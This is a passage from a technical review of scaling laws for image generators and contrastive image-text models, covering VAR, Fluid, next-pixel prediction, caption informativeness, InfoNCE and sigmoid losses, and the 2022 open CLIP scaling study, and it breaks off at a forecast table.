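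FID can also rank systems in the wrong order. As a baseline, Yu and colleagues looked up the training picture that best fitted each caption instead of generating one. These pictures had a worse FID than Parti's (17.97 against 7.23), yet people judged them more realistic 54.8% of the time. Repeated pictures are a likely reason for the worse FID. When the team ran the same kind of lookup on MS-COCO's training pictures, it returned only 17,782 different pictures for 30,000 captions. The resulting FID was worse than that of a random sample, which they attributed to the duplicates.

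### VAR

Row-by-row order is natural for text but arbitrary for images. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with "next-scale prediction". The paper's model, VAR, begins with a single code for the whole picture, then predicts larger and larger grids of codes, each adding detail that the smaller ones left out. It predicts all the codes in a grid at once, so a 256-by-256-pixel picture takes 10 steps.

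The team trained twelve models, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, going through them 200 to 350 times. They fitted power laws to the loss and to the token error rate, the share of codes the model predicts wrongly.

| Quantity | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, all grids | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Loss, final grid | 0.23 | 0.13 |
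| Token error rate, all grids | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Token error rate, final grid | 0.016 | 0.0067 |

On logarithmic axes, the data fall almost exactly on straight lines, with correlation coefficients near −0.998 for model size and −0.99 for compute. Increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the loss over all grids by 37%, but the token error rate by only about 2%. Tian and colleagues define this loss as the reducible loss divided by the irreducible loss, but do not report the irreducible loss, so readers cannot calculate how much the total loss improved.

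The high correlations are good evidence that the trend is smooth within the range tested, but weaker evidence that it continues beyond it, because a gentle bend would hardly lower the correlations. The number of passes through the data also varied with model size, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

Picture quality improved along with the loss. FID fell from 3.30 at 310 million parameters to 2.57 at 600 million, 2.09 at 1 billion and 1.92 at 2 billion. Real ImageNet photographs score 1.78, and the team reached 1.73 by discarding the largest model's weaker pictures. Once a generator scores better than real photographs, FID can no longer detect further improvement.

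FID also depends on generation settings that have little to do with the loss. In the 310-million-parameter model, Tian and colleagues cut FID from 4.95 to 3.60 by limiting each choice to the 600 most likely codes and strengthening the influence of the requested category. These changes improved FID more than tripling the model's size did.

VAR generates a picture from one of ImageNet's thousand category labels rather than from text. Tian and colleagues left text prompts to future work, so VAR's scaling laws are evidence about modeling pictures at a useful resolution, but not about following captions.

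### Fluid

The most direct test of whether loss predicts picture quality comes from *Fluid* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024), in which a team from Google DeepMind and MIT trained text-to-image models that differed in two respects.

One difference between the designs was whether they used discrete or continuous tokens. Discrete tokens are codes from a fixed list, as in DALL-E and Parti. Continuous tokens are short lists of numbers that can take any value, so they preserve more of the picture. To predict continuous tokens, the team attached a small diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Both kinds of design used 256 tokens per picture.

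The other difference was the order of generation. In the fixed order, the model predicts tokens from left to right and top to bottom, and each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. In the random order, it fills in several tokens at a time at scattered positions, using all the tokens it already has.

The team trained each of the four combinations at sizes from about 150 million to 3 billion parameters, for a million steps on batches of 2,048 captioned pictures. They measured validation loss on 30,000 MS-COCO pictures, which came from a different source than the training data.

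| Tokens | Order | Validation loss | Picture scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Fixed | Power law | FID and GenEval level off near 1 billion parameters |
| Discrete | Random | Power law | FID improves slowly; GenEval beats fixed order |
| Continuous | Fixed | Power law | FID improves faster than with discrete tokens; GenEval trails random order |
| Continuous | Random | Power law | Both improve up to 3 billion parameters and are the best of the four |

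The loss fell steadily as models grew in every design, but the pictures did not always get better. In the design closest to DALL-E and Parti, which uses discrete tokens in a fixed order, tripling the model from 1 to 3 billion parameters lowered the loss but brought little or no gain in either picture score.

Fan and colleagues have a plausible explanation for each weakness. Even a model that predicts discrete tokens perfectly cannot restore the detail lost in making them. Their discrete-token models could not draw an accurate Mona Lisa even at 3 billion parameters, because the network that turns tokens back into pixels could not reproduce it. A model that draws in a fixed order cannot reconsider the overall layout once it has drawn the top of a picture, and the fixed-order models did worst on counting and position, where layout matters most.

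The designs' losses are not directly comparable, because the loss is cross-entropy in nats for discrete tokens and the small diffusion model's error for continuous tokens. A developer therefore could not have chosen the best design by picking the lowest loss.

Within the best design, which the team named Fluid, loss was a good guide. Across model sizes, its correlation with FID was 0.917 and with GenEval −0.931. These figures are less impressive than they look, since any two quantities that both improve with scale will be strongly correlated. The link also weakened slightly at 3 billion parameters, and a larger model then gave a mixed result:

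| Fluid parameters | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| 369 million | 7.23 | 0.62 |
| 665 million | 6.84 | 0.65 |
| 1.1 billion | 6.59 | 0.67 |
| 3.1 billion | 6.41 | 0.70 |
| 10.5 billion | 6.16 | 0.69 |

With about 2,200 pictures, chance alone could explain the drop from 0.70 to 0.69. But continuing the earlier trend would have given about 0.74, so prompt-following seems to have stalled while FID kept improving. The smallest model in the table has the same FID as the 20-billion-parameter Parti, even though Parti's score used the best of 16 pictures and the smaller model's did not. On this measure, a better design helped more than a fiftyfold increase in size.

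### Next-pixel prediction and its forecast

If codes lose information, one alternative is to go back to raw pixels. Yan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so with uncaptioned pictures, mostly of 32 by 32 pixels, using the IsoFLOP method. They did 35 training runs at each of three resolutions, with compute budgets of up to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs at 32 by 32. They looked for the best model size by three standards.

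| Standard, at 32 by 32 pixels | Model size grows as | Data grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel loss | C^0.55 | C^0.45 |
| ImageNet classification | C^0.56 | C^0.44 |
| Completing a half-hidden picture | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |

For classification, the team froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features. For completion, they gave the model the top half of a picture and had it generate the bottom half. They scored the completions with a Fréchet distance that uses features from another network, DINOv2, so the scores are not comparable with FID.

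Splitting compute to minimise loss is nearly right for classification but gives too little data for generation. Yan and colleagues suggest that generating a picture requires fine texture and rare cases, which take more examples to learn, while recognising a category does not require them. They write that data must grow "three to five times faster" for generation, but the exponents of 0.51 and 0.44 are much closer than that. The phrase better describes the amounts of data. At 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, their projections for 32 by 32 pixels call for about 3.5 and 4 times as many pictures for generation as for classification. The exponents may be slightly off because the IsoFLOP method has a known bias and every model used the same batch size and peak learning rate.

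Within a modest range, the predictions were very accurate. The team trained two more models with five times the largest budget used in the fit. They predicted a classification accuracy of 46.39% and got 46.41%, and predicted a Fréchet distance of 244 and got 240.

They also projected results at 10²⁴ FLOPs, thousands of times beyond the largest run:

| Pixels | Classification accuracy | Best setup for classification | Fréchet distance | Best setup for generation |
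|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 54.4% | 23 billion parameters, 29 billion pictures | 813 | 10 billion parameters, 66 billion pictures |
| 32 by 32 | 79.0% | 40 billion parameters, 4.1 billion pictures | 327 | 10 billion parameters, 16 billion pictures |
| 64 by 64 | 84.9% | 81 billion parameters, 0.5 billion pictures | 93 | 20 billion parameters, 2.1 billion pictures |

At higher resolution, the best split of compute between model size and training data shifts towards larger models. For generation, the projections imply that the best model size grows with compute C as about C^0.45 at 16 by 16 pixels, C^0.48 at 32 by 32 and C^0.58 at 64 by 64. One reason is that a larger picture has many more pixels to learn from, so the model needs fewer pictures. An exponent measured on thumbnails therefore should not be applied to full-sized images.

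In November 2025, Yan and colleagues forecast that modeling images pixel by pixel would become feasible within five years. They reasoned that the method is limited by compute rather than data, and that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. However, the 10²⁴ FLOPs it would need is less than twice what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, so the compute already exists. It is less clear that anyone will want to use it this way, because the team reports that other methods reach comparable classification accuracy with 2 to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, thousands of times less.

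The projected scores also follow straight lines against the logarithm of compute, which cannot continue for long. At 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy rises by 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, which would take it past 100% at 10²⁶ FLOPs. The Fréchet distance would fall to about 21 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, below the 49.6 that real pictures score when shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. If the lines flatten before 10²⁴ FLOPs, the forecast is too optimistic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the trends may change at larger scales.

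### Which current generators are autoregressive

After the first DALL-E, OpenAI switched to diffusion for its image generators, then returned to autoregression in March 2025 with the image generator in GPT-4o. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this generator as autoregressive and embedded in the same model that handles text.

It may not be purely autoregressive. A sample picture on OpenAI's launch page shows a whiteboard diagram in which tokens pass through a transformer and then a diffusion stage to become pixels. The newsletter Interconnects reported that a similar design was the best outside guess. OpenAI has since released newer generators, including the one announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and the 2025 description does not establish how the latest version works.

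Several leading open models do not generate pictures autoregressively. Qwen-Image and BAGEL, for example, use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

### Caption detail and the training loss

The studies above varied the model, the data or the compute. In July 2026, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, held these fixed and varied how much the captions reveal about the pictures. Their generator was BAGEL. In flow matching, training mixes a picture x with random noise ε in some proportion t,

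x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

and the network, given the mixture and the caption, predicts ε − x. The loss is the mean squared error of this prediction.

The ByteDance team captioned the same pictures in 15 ways and trained one model on each set of captions. Three sets were ordinary prose of increasing length. The others were structured descriptions, with labelled fields for things like the scene, the objects, and their positions and relationships. Some sets omitted fields or gave positions less precisely.

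To measure how informative a caption is, they had a separate vision-language model read it with and without the picture and added up the difference in log-probability over the words that carry content:

GPG = Σ [log p(word | picture, earlier words) − log p(word | earlier words)]

GPG stands for grounded perplexity gain. If the word "red" has a probability of 0.1 without the picture and 0.8 with it, it adds ln 8, or 2.1 nats. The idea is close to the mutual information that Henighan and colleagues estimated in 2020, but the estimate comes from an outside model instead of the generator. Across the 15 sets, GPG ranged from 106 to 211 nats per caption, and the final loss fell in nearly a straight line:

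loss = 0.4549 − 0.0000845 × GPG

The correlation was −0.984. A second measure, effective detailness (ED), compares the attributes listed in a caption with those visible in the picture, and penalizes false details more than missing ones. The loss followed a power law in this measure, 0.42 × ED^−0.207, with a correlation of −0.971. Both relations, when fitted to nine of the sets, predicted the loss on the other six with an average error of less than 0.001.

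Longer prose captions hardly changed the loss, which stayed between 0.4452 and 0.4454 across the three prose sets. With structured captions, it fell from 0.4466 with the fewest fields to 0.4370 with all of them. That is a drop of only about 2%, yet the score on GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, rose from 46.8 to 57.7. Fuller prompts also contributed to this gain, because a language model expanded each user's request into the same format as the training captions. The small drop in loss is to be expected given the 2020 finding that captions account for a tiny part of the loss on a picture.

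Chen and colleagues call the relation an empirical calibration and not a theorem. Information theory does show that an informative caption reduces uncertainty about a picture:

H(picture | caption) = H(picture) − I(picture; caption)

But this identity concerns true entropies in nats. GPG is one model's estimate of the information, and the loss is a squared error, which has no fixed conversion into nats. The identity therefore does not imply a straight line between GPG and the loss, or determine the line's slope. The slope depends on the generator, the captions and the scoring model, and it became somewhat steeper as training continued.

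The calibration also depends on choices the team made while working with the same 15 sets. Weighting missing and false details equally in the second measure cuts the share of variation it explains from 94% to 54%. One alternative scoring model reversed the GPG trend until the team converted the captions' position coordinates into a format it could read. Because the team trained only one model on each set of captions, they could not measure how much the loss varies between runs. The relation is useful for comparing caption styles before an expensive training run with the same setup, but a new generator would need its own fit.

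## Whether the contrastive loss itself follows a scaling law

Studies of autoregressive models usually fit scaling laws to the loss itself, while studies of CLIP mostly fit them to the error rate on tasks such as ImageNet classification. Cherti and colleagues fit error rates in 2022, and *Model Steering* (2025) used the same kind of fit to compare two training methods. CLIP studies use error rates partly because the contrastive loss depends on batch size, and partly because a lower training loss does not always improve results on the tasks people care about.

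Nobody seems to have published a fitted law for the contrastive loss of real image-text models. The available evidence comes from theory, text search and records of user behaviour.

### The InfoNCE loss

Take a batch of B image-caption pairs. Let xᵢ be the vector of image i and yⱼ the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1, so that xᵢ·yⱼ is their cosine similarity. CLIP's loss is

L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ ln( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + ln( e^(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

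The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all B captions. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i. The learned parameter t sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

Suppose a batch of three pairs has these similarities:

| | "bus" caption | "cat" caption | "beach" caption |
|---|---|---|---|
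| Bus photo | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cat photo | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Beach photo | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With t = 10, the bus photo's row becomes e⁵, e¹ and e³, or about 148, 3 and 20. The right caption gets a probability of 148/171, or 0.87, and a loss of 0.14 nats. The losses for the other two rows are 0.09 and 0.14, and the losses for the columns are 0.07, 0.07 and 0.35. The beach caption has the highest loss because the bus photo is almost as similar to it as the beach photo is. The six losses average 0.14 nats.

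With t = 1, the same vectors would have a loss of 0.91 nats. A change in t can therefore lower the loss during training even if the model ranks every caption as before.

### Why the batch size matters

A model that guesses at random has a contrastive loss of ln B, where B is the number of pairs in a batch. This is 10.4 nats for the original CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs and 11.4 nats for the larger batches used by Cherti and colleagues.

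The batch size also changes the loss of a good model. Suppose that in a batch of 32,768, all the wrong captions together get as much probability as the right one, so the right one has a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69 nats. With the same model and a batch of 88,000, there are 2.7 times as many wrong captions, so the right one's probability drops to about 0.27 and the loss nearly doubles to 1.31 nats.

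For the same reason, the floor of a contrastive loss does not estimate the entropy of the data, as the floor of an autoregressive loss might. It reflects how often even a perfect model would be unsure which caption in the batch belongs to a picture, for example because two photographs have the caption "a dog". More detailed captions would lower this floor, even though they contain more information and are harder to predict word by word.

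The contrastive loss is more closely related to the mutual information I between images and captions. Cherti and colleagues cite a bound from the original work on InfoNCE:

I ≥ ln B − L

If a model has a loss of 2 nats on new pairs in batches of 32,768, images and captions share at least 8.4 nats of information. Since the loss cannot be negative, this lower bound cannot exceed 10.4 nats at this batch size, however good the model is. A lower bound of 20 nats would require a batch of at least 485 million pairs. The ByteDance team used a different method to estimate 106 to 211 nats per caption, and no possible batch is large enough to give a lower bound that high.

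A larger batch raises the limit on what we can infer from the loss but doesn't add information to the captions, though Cherti and colleagues present the bound as a reason to make batches as large as possible. In their tests, going from about 32,000 pairs to 86,000–88,000 changed results by only 0.2–0.5%, while the loss of a model guessing at random would have risen by about 1 nat. They could therefore compare accuracy across batch sizes, but not raw losses.

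### The sigmoid loss

SigLIP, a later contrastive model from Google DeepMind, replaces the choice among B captions with a yes-or-no question about each pair: do this image and this caption belong together? Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, define the loss as

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) )

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability, and zᵢⱼ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other. The bias b is also learned. Almost all the pairs in a batch are mismatched, so b starts at −10, which makes the predicted probability of a match low at first.

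Each term of the sigmoid loss depends on a single pair, so the computer can work through the table of similarities in small blocks without holding it all in memory. On four of Google's TPU chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the usual one.

However, the total still depends on the batch size. A model that uses only the fact that one caption in B is right, and so gives every pair a probability of 1/B, has a sigmoid loss of about ln B + 1, which is 11.4 nats at a batch size of 32,768 and 14.9 at about a million. Sigmoid losses are therefore no more comparable across batch sizes than InfoNCE losses are.

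Zhai and colleagues tested batches of up to one million pairs and measured accuracy. When they kept a pretrained image encoder fixed and trained only the text encoder, the sigmoid loss did much better than InfoNCE with batches below 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew. Accuracy largely levelled off at around 32,000 and rose only slightly up to 256,000. When they trained both encoders, the best batch was 32,000 for the sigmoid loss and 98,000 for InfoNCE, and both losses did worse at 307,000. In a version covering more than 100 languages, increasing the batch from 32,000 to 240,000 left ImageNet accuracy at about 73% but cut average retrieval across 36 languages from 34.9% to 32.7%.

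These optimal batch sizes depend on training length and dataset size. With a fixed number of examples, a larger batch means fewer updates, and Zhai and colleagues found that very large batches helped only when training was long. *Breaking the Memory Barrier* (2024) reports that the best size grows with the dataset. Performance levelled off at a batch size of 32,000 on about 12 million pairs and at 256,000 on 400 million. That study used the same learning rate throughout, which may have worsened results for the largest batches.

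### Theory about the number of wrong answers

Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, the paper on Google's BASIC model, give a theoretical argument for large batches. They proved that the gap between a contrastive model's loss in training and on new data is at most of order

1/√n + 1/√B

where n is the number of training pairs. More data alone cannot bring this bound to zero if the batch stays small. They had to multiply their loss by the batch size first, because otherwise it would shrink to zero as the batch grew and make large batches look better than they are. Their loss also leaves out the logarithm in InfoNCE, as *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) points out.

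Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, proved a similar bound with the logarithm included, for models that compare every image with the same set of wrong captions. They also connected the loss to retrieval. Their measure of retrieval is the chance that a model ranks a matching item above a mismatched one. With the loss in nats, their result is

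shortfall in that chance ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

where both quantities are relative to the best possible scoring function. An excess of 0.02 nats guarantees a shortfall of at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 100 points, which guarantees nothing. To halve the guaranteed shortfall, one has to cut the excess loss to a quarter.

These are upper limits, and real models may improve faster or slower than the limits. The constants are also enormous. With similarities between −1 and 1 and t = 10, the bound Li and colleagues give for the effect of wrong answers contains a factor of e⁴⁰, about 10¹⁷, which makes it too loose to be useful for actual batch sizes. Li and colleagues trained real CLIP models with different numbers of wrong answers. The benefit levelled off beyond a certain number, as they expected, but they measured it by accuracy and retrieval and did not fit a law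 to the loss.

### A scaling law derived for a simplified model

*Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) derives a full scaling law for a contrastive loss by greatly simplifying the problem.

In their model, the two items in a pair are lists of random numbers with bell-curve distributions. Both contain the same underlying signal, and each has its own noise. The learner scores how well two items match using one M × M table of adjustable numbers instead of two neural networks. It uses only the M most important directions in the data. The loss compares each item with the whole population of wrong answers, so it has no batch size and no ln B limit.

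They assume that the strength of the signal in the i-th direction falls as i^(−p), and the noise as i^(−r), with the signal falling faster. If q = 2(p − r) − 1, the loss above its floor is roughly

M^(−q) + T^(−q/2r) + P/n

T is the length of training (the number of steps times the learning rate) and n is the number of pairs. The first term is the extra loss from using a small model, the second is from stopping training early, and the third is from fitting noise in limited data. In the third term, P counts the combinations of directions that the model has learned. This is because a contrastive model learns how each direction in one item relates to each direction in the other, whereas an ordinary regression learns directions one at a time. P grows with training, up to M², so training for too long can increase the loss on new data.

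The compute C in this model is proportional to steps × n × M², because every step uses all the data. Leaving out logarithms, Chen, Zhou and Zhou derive these rules for dividing it:

| Quantity | If q < 2r − 1 | If 2r − 1 < q < 2r |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension M | C^(1/(4r+3)) | C^(1/(2r+4+q)) |
| Number of pairs n | C^((2r+1)/(4r+3)) | C^((q+2)/(2r+4+q)) |
| Training length T | C^(2r/(4r+3)) | C^(2r/(2r+4+q)) |
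| Loss above the floor | C^(−q/(4r+3)) | C^(−q/(2r+4+q)) |

For example, if p = 3 and r = 2, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.09). Ten times the compute cuts it by 19%, and the best way to use that compute is to have 2.8 times as many pairs, 2.3 times as much training and a dimension 1.2 times as large. If p is 3.9 instead, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.25). The theory therefore predicts a power law, but the exponent depends on p and r, which the study does not estimate for images and captions. The proof also requires training length to stay below about n/M, so the first column may not describe the best possible division of compute.

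The experiments use artificial data generated from the same model. The penalty for a small model fell with an exponent of 2.01, where the prediction was 2.00, and the penalty for stopping early fell with an exponent of 0.86, where the prediction was 0.91. These results are a good check on the derivation, but they do not test whether the assumptions fit real data. Chen, Zhou and Zhou say that the model is not a quantitative description of how CLIP scales.

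### Direct measurements of the loss

The clearest measurements come from text search. In *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval*, Fang, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained models to match search queries with relevant passages. They measured each model's loss when choosing the right passage from a set that also held 256 random wrong ones. The losses are comparable because every model chose from the same number of passages, so guessing would always give 5.55 nats.

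In *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models* (2024), Ziarko, Jiang and colleagues measured the loss of models that match related texts, using batches of 1,024. They started from language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and varied the compute spent on the contrastive stage.

| Study | Texts | What varied | Exponent | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | English search | Model size | 0.53 | 0.04 |
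| Fang and colleagues | Chinese search | Model size | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Fang and colleagues | English search | Labelled pairs | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Fang and colleagues | Chinese search | Labelled pairs | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Ziarko and colleagues | Related English texts | Compute | 0.21–0.22 | None fitted |

The fits are good, which shows that a contrastive loss can follow a power law when the number of wrong answers stays fixed. The exponents are less likely to carry over to CLIP. The exponent for data is twice as large in English as in Chinese, so it depends heavily on the dataset. Both teams also started from pretrained language models, so a larger model may do better partly because it learned more beforehand. The compute in the last row leaves out that earlier training. The search models had at most 87 million parameters, yet Fang and colleagues extrapolated their law to recommend a 13-billion-parameter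 model for a budget of $20,000.

Fang and colleagues found that the loss closely tracked standard measures of search quality, but that those measures improved sharply once the loss fell below about 0.25 nats. Models with similar losses could also differ in search quality. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) has since used the same kind of loss to fit scaling laws for model size and embedding dimension.

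Two studies of user behaviour suggest that results depend on the choice of wrong answers. *Scaling Law for Recommendation Models* (2021) reports a power law between compute and contrastive loss, but suggests that batch size makes the true relationship more complicated. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, tested this more directly with models that predict a shopper's next action. He varied the number of wrong answers used in training, then measured each model's loss against the other items in a batch and against the full product catalogue. At the largest compute budget, the two losses gave almost opposite rankings of the models, with a correlation of −0.95. For six models that differed in size instead, the correlation was +0.66.

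A scaling study of CLIP's loss would therefore have to test every model on the same held-out pairs with the same set of wrong answers, whatever batch size the model was trained with. It would also have to check that the ranking of models stays the same when the set of wrong answers gets larger.

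## The 2022 open study of CLIP models

When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, its researchers ran five versions of the model through 39 zero-shot evaluations on 36 datasets. The largest version used 44 times as much compute per image as the smallest. They reported that average error fell smoothly as compute increased, following a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, but results on individual tasks were much more erratic. The researchers could not tell whether this was random variation between training runs or whether more compute made the models worse at some tasks. They estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to match the best existing systems overall, which was infeasible with the hardware of the time.

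All five versions had trained on the same 400 million pairs for the same number of passes, so the trend reflected model size alone. Because OpenAI kept the pairs private, outsiders also could not test the effect of the data. In December 2022, Cherti and colleagues published a much larger study that anyone could reproduce. They used public data from LAION, a nonprofit that compiles open datasets, and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP's training code.

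### Design

The team varied the model, the number of unique pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion) and the number of samples seen in training (3, 13 or 34 billion).

| Model | Parameters | Multiply-adds per pair |
|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 151 million | 7 billion |
| B/16 | 150 million | 21 billion |
| L/14 | 428 million | 88 billion |
| H/14 | 986 million | 191 billion |
| g/14 | 1.37 billion | 291 billion |

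The letter in each name gives the size of the image encoder, and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches it cuts the picture into. B/32 and B/16 have almost the same number of parameters, but B/16 cuts the picture into four times as many patches and needs nearly three times the compute. Parameter counts therefore don't reliably show how much compute these models need, and Cherti and colleagues measured compute as multiply-adds per pair times samples seen. Multiplying this figure by six gives training FLOPs, for the same reasons as in the C ≈ 6ND rule. The run that used the most compute, H/14 on 34 billion samples, took about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the same as DALL-E and about 290 times as much as the run that used the least.

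Each of the three smaller models was trained on all nine combinations of dataset and training length. H/14 and g/14 were each trained once on the largest dataset, for 34 billion and 13 billion samples respectively. Training all 29 models took more than a million GPU-hours. Each training length had a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, which avoids a known flaw in early studies of language models.

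To find the scaling law, Cherti and colleagues divided the compute axis into bins, kept the best model in each bin and fitted

error = k × C^(−α)

Cherti and colleagues give k = 5.86 and α = 0.11 for ImageNet error, with C in billions of multiply-adds. For the H/14 run, C is 6.5 × 10¹², and the formula gives an error of 22.8%. The measured error was 22.0%, and most of the difference comes from rounding in the published constants.

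Most of the 29 models do not affect such a fit. L/14 with 3 billion samples used about as much compute as B/32 with 34 billion, but the best L/14 scored 69.3% on ImageNet and the best B/32 only 66.5%. If both were in the same bin, only the L/14 would count toward the fit. The fitted line thus describes the best models from a coarse search, and a finer search at each budget would probably have found better ones. Cherti and colleagues acknowledged that they had few data points and could not fully tune the largest models. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) later repeated the analysis with much denser measurements.

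### Different exponents for different training data

For comparison, the team fitted the same kind of law to OpenAI's B/32, B/16 and L/14 models. The table gives the exponent α and, in brackets, the share of errors that a tenfold increase in compute removes.

| Test | Trained on LAION's pairs | Trained on OpenAI's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.11 (22%) | 0.16 (31%) |
| Five robustness sets | 0.13 (26%) | 0.24 (42%) |
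| MS-COCO retrieval | 0.08 (17%) | 0.05 (11%) |
| Flickr30K retrieval | 0.19 (35%) | 0.10 (21%) |

The robustness sets use ImageNet's categories but contain harder pictures, such as sketches and objects in unusual positions. In the retrieval tests, the model ranks a collection of pictures against a caption and makes an error if the right picture is not among its top five. MS-COCO's test collection has 5,000 pictures and Flickr30K's has 1,000.

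OpenAI's models improve faster with compute on ImageNet and its variants, and the LAION-trained models improve faster on retrieval. Among the L/14 models, OpenAI's scored 75.5% on ImageNet and the best LAION-trained one scored 75.2%. But in MS-COCO retrieval, the LAION-trained model found the right picture 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's.

The two columns of exponents are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's three models differ only in size, while the LAION-trained models also differ in data and training length. A fairer comparison uses only the LAION models trained, like OpenAI's, on 400 million pairs for 13 billion samples. OpenAI's models then lead on ImageNet by 0.4 percentage points for B/32, 1.3 for B/16 and 2.8 for L/14. The exponents calculated from the smallest and largest of these models are 0.16 for OpenAI and 0.12 for LAION, a slightly smaller gap than in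 the table.

Cherti and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. OpenAI gathered its pairs by searching for 500,000 terms, including the entries of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. LAION collected pairs from the web and kept those with a high enough similarity score from OpenAI's B/32 model. Selecting pairs by how well the caption matches the picture could plausibly favour retrieval, which also tests how well a model matches captions to pictures.

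The researchers also looked for other explanations. The model designs were identical and the training procedures nearly identical, except that the LAION-trained models usually used larger batches. In the control experiments, larger batches raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and much of this could be chance, since two runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points. If anything, larger batches helped the LAION-trained models, so they cannot explain OpenAI's lead on ImageNet. The controls did not measure retrieval, where larger batches might account for part of LAION's lead, though probably not for ten points. OpenAI also trained CLIP models with a different type of image encoder on the same pairs, and these showed the same pattern, so the encoder design is an unlikely cause.

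Other results in the study support the data explanation. LAION's L/14, trained on 400 million pairs, identified 89.5% of cars by make and model, against 77.8% for OpenAI's, so OpenAI's data are not better for classification in general. OpenAI's L/14 also kept its ImageNet advantage after the image encoders were trained further on ImageNet's labelled pictures. It reached 87.9%, against 87.3% for the LAION-trained L/14 and 87.6% for the much larger H/14. This suggests the data affected what the encoder learned about pictures, not just how well the model represented the category names.

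Training the same models on both datasets with identical settings would settle the question, but OpenAI keeps its dataset private. The data explanation is still the most convincing one available. It implies that a CLIP exponent is specific to a combination of dataset and task. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, errors would fall by about two thirds with an exponent of 0.16 and by about half with an exponent of 0.11.

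### Bottlenecks

A larger dataset did not always help. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Model and samples seen | 80 million unique pairs | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 13 billion | 56.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| B/32, 34 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| B/16, 13 billion | 60.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| B/16, 34 billion | 61.3 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| L/14, 13 billion | 64.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
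| L/14, 34 billion | 64.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

L/14 is the clearest example. Increasing the number of unique pairs from 400 million to 2.3 billion made no difference with 13 billion samples seen, but added 1.3 points with 34 billion. The benefit of longer training likewise depended on having enough data. Increasing the samples seen from 13 to 34 billion improved L/14's retrieval on MS-COCO by 0.2 points with 400 million unique pairs and by 1.9 points with 2.3 billion.

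Cherti and colleagues call these effects bottlenecks. A model trained on 13 billion samples goes through 400 million pairs about 32 times and would still gain nearly as much from another pass as from new pairs, so the length of training limits it. At 34 billion samples, it has made about 85 passes and gains less from repeated pairs, so the shortage of new ones begins to matter. With 80 million pairs, 34 billion samples means more than 400 passes, and B/32 gained nothing from the last 260 or so.

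The results for B/32, the study's leading example, are harder to interpret because batch size varied along with dataset size. Increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs appears to lower the model's accuracy by 0.7 points with 13 billion samples and raise it by 2.4 with 34 billion. At 13 billion samples, the run on the smaller dataset used a large batch and the run on the larger one used a small batch, and at 34 billion this was reversed. In the control experiments, batch size changed this model's accuracy by about half a point. Allowing for that, the loss shrinks to about 0.2 points, which is within the noise, and the gain to about 1.9. The bottleneck is still there, but there is no good evidence that the extra data did harm. B/16 didn't fit the description exactly either. It gained about a point from the larger dataset at 13 billion samples, though batch size may explain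 half of that.

Bottlenecks complicate any scaling law that has compute as its only variable. Ten times the compute produces the improvement predicted by the fitted law only if the developer increases model size, dataset size and training length together. A developer who uses all the extra compute for more passes through the same 80 million pairs may see no improvement.

### The forecasts and how they turned out

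Cherti and colleagues used the ImageNet law to predict the accuracy of models they had not trained, including G/14. That model has 2.54 billion parameters and uses 533 billion multiply-adds per image-text pair.

| Model | Samples seen | Forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| g/14 | 34 billion | 79.1% | 78.4% |
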